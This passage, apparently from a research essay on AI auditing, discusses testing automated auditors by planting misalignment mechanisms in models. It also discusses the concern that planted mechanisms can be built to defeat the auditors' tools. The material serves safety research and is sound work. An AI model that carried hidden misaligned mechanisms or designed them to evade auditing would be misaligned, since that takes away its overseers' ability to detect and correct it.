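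Researchers can measure that chance by planting mechanisms in models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and auditors given their method found the cause of the misalignment more often than auditors without it. To test claims that a mechanism is absent, researchers would also have to include harmless models and count how often the auditors correctly cleared them.

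Greenblatt and colleagues foresaw a problem with such tests. If the people planting the mechanism can use only a few methods, it may be easier to find than a natural one. If they can use any method, they can design it to defeat the auditors' tools, even tools that would work on a natural one. Comparing a team that has partial explanations with one that has fuller ones would therefore not reveal a change of use if the mechanisms were so obvious that both teams found them, or so well hidden that both missed them.
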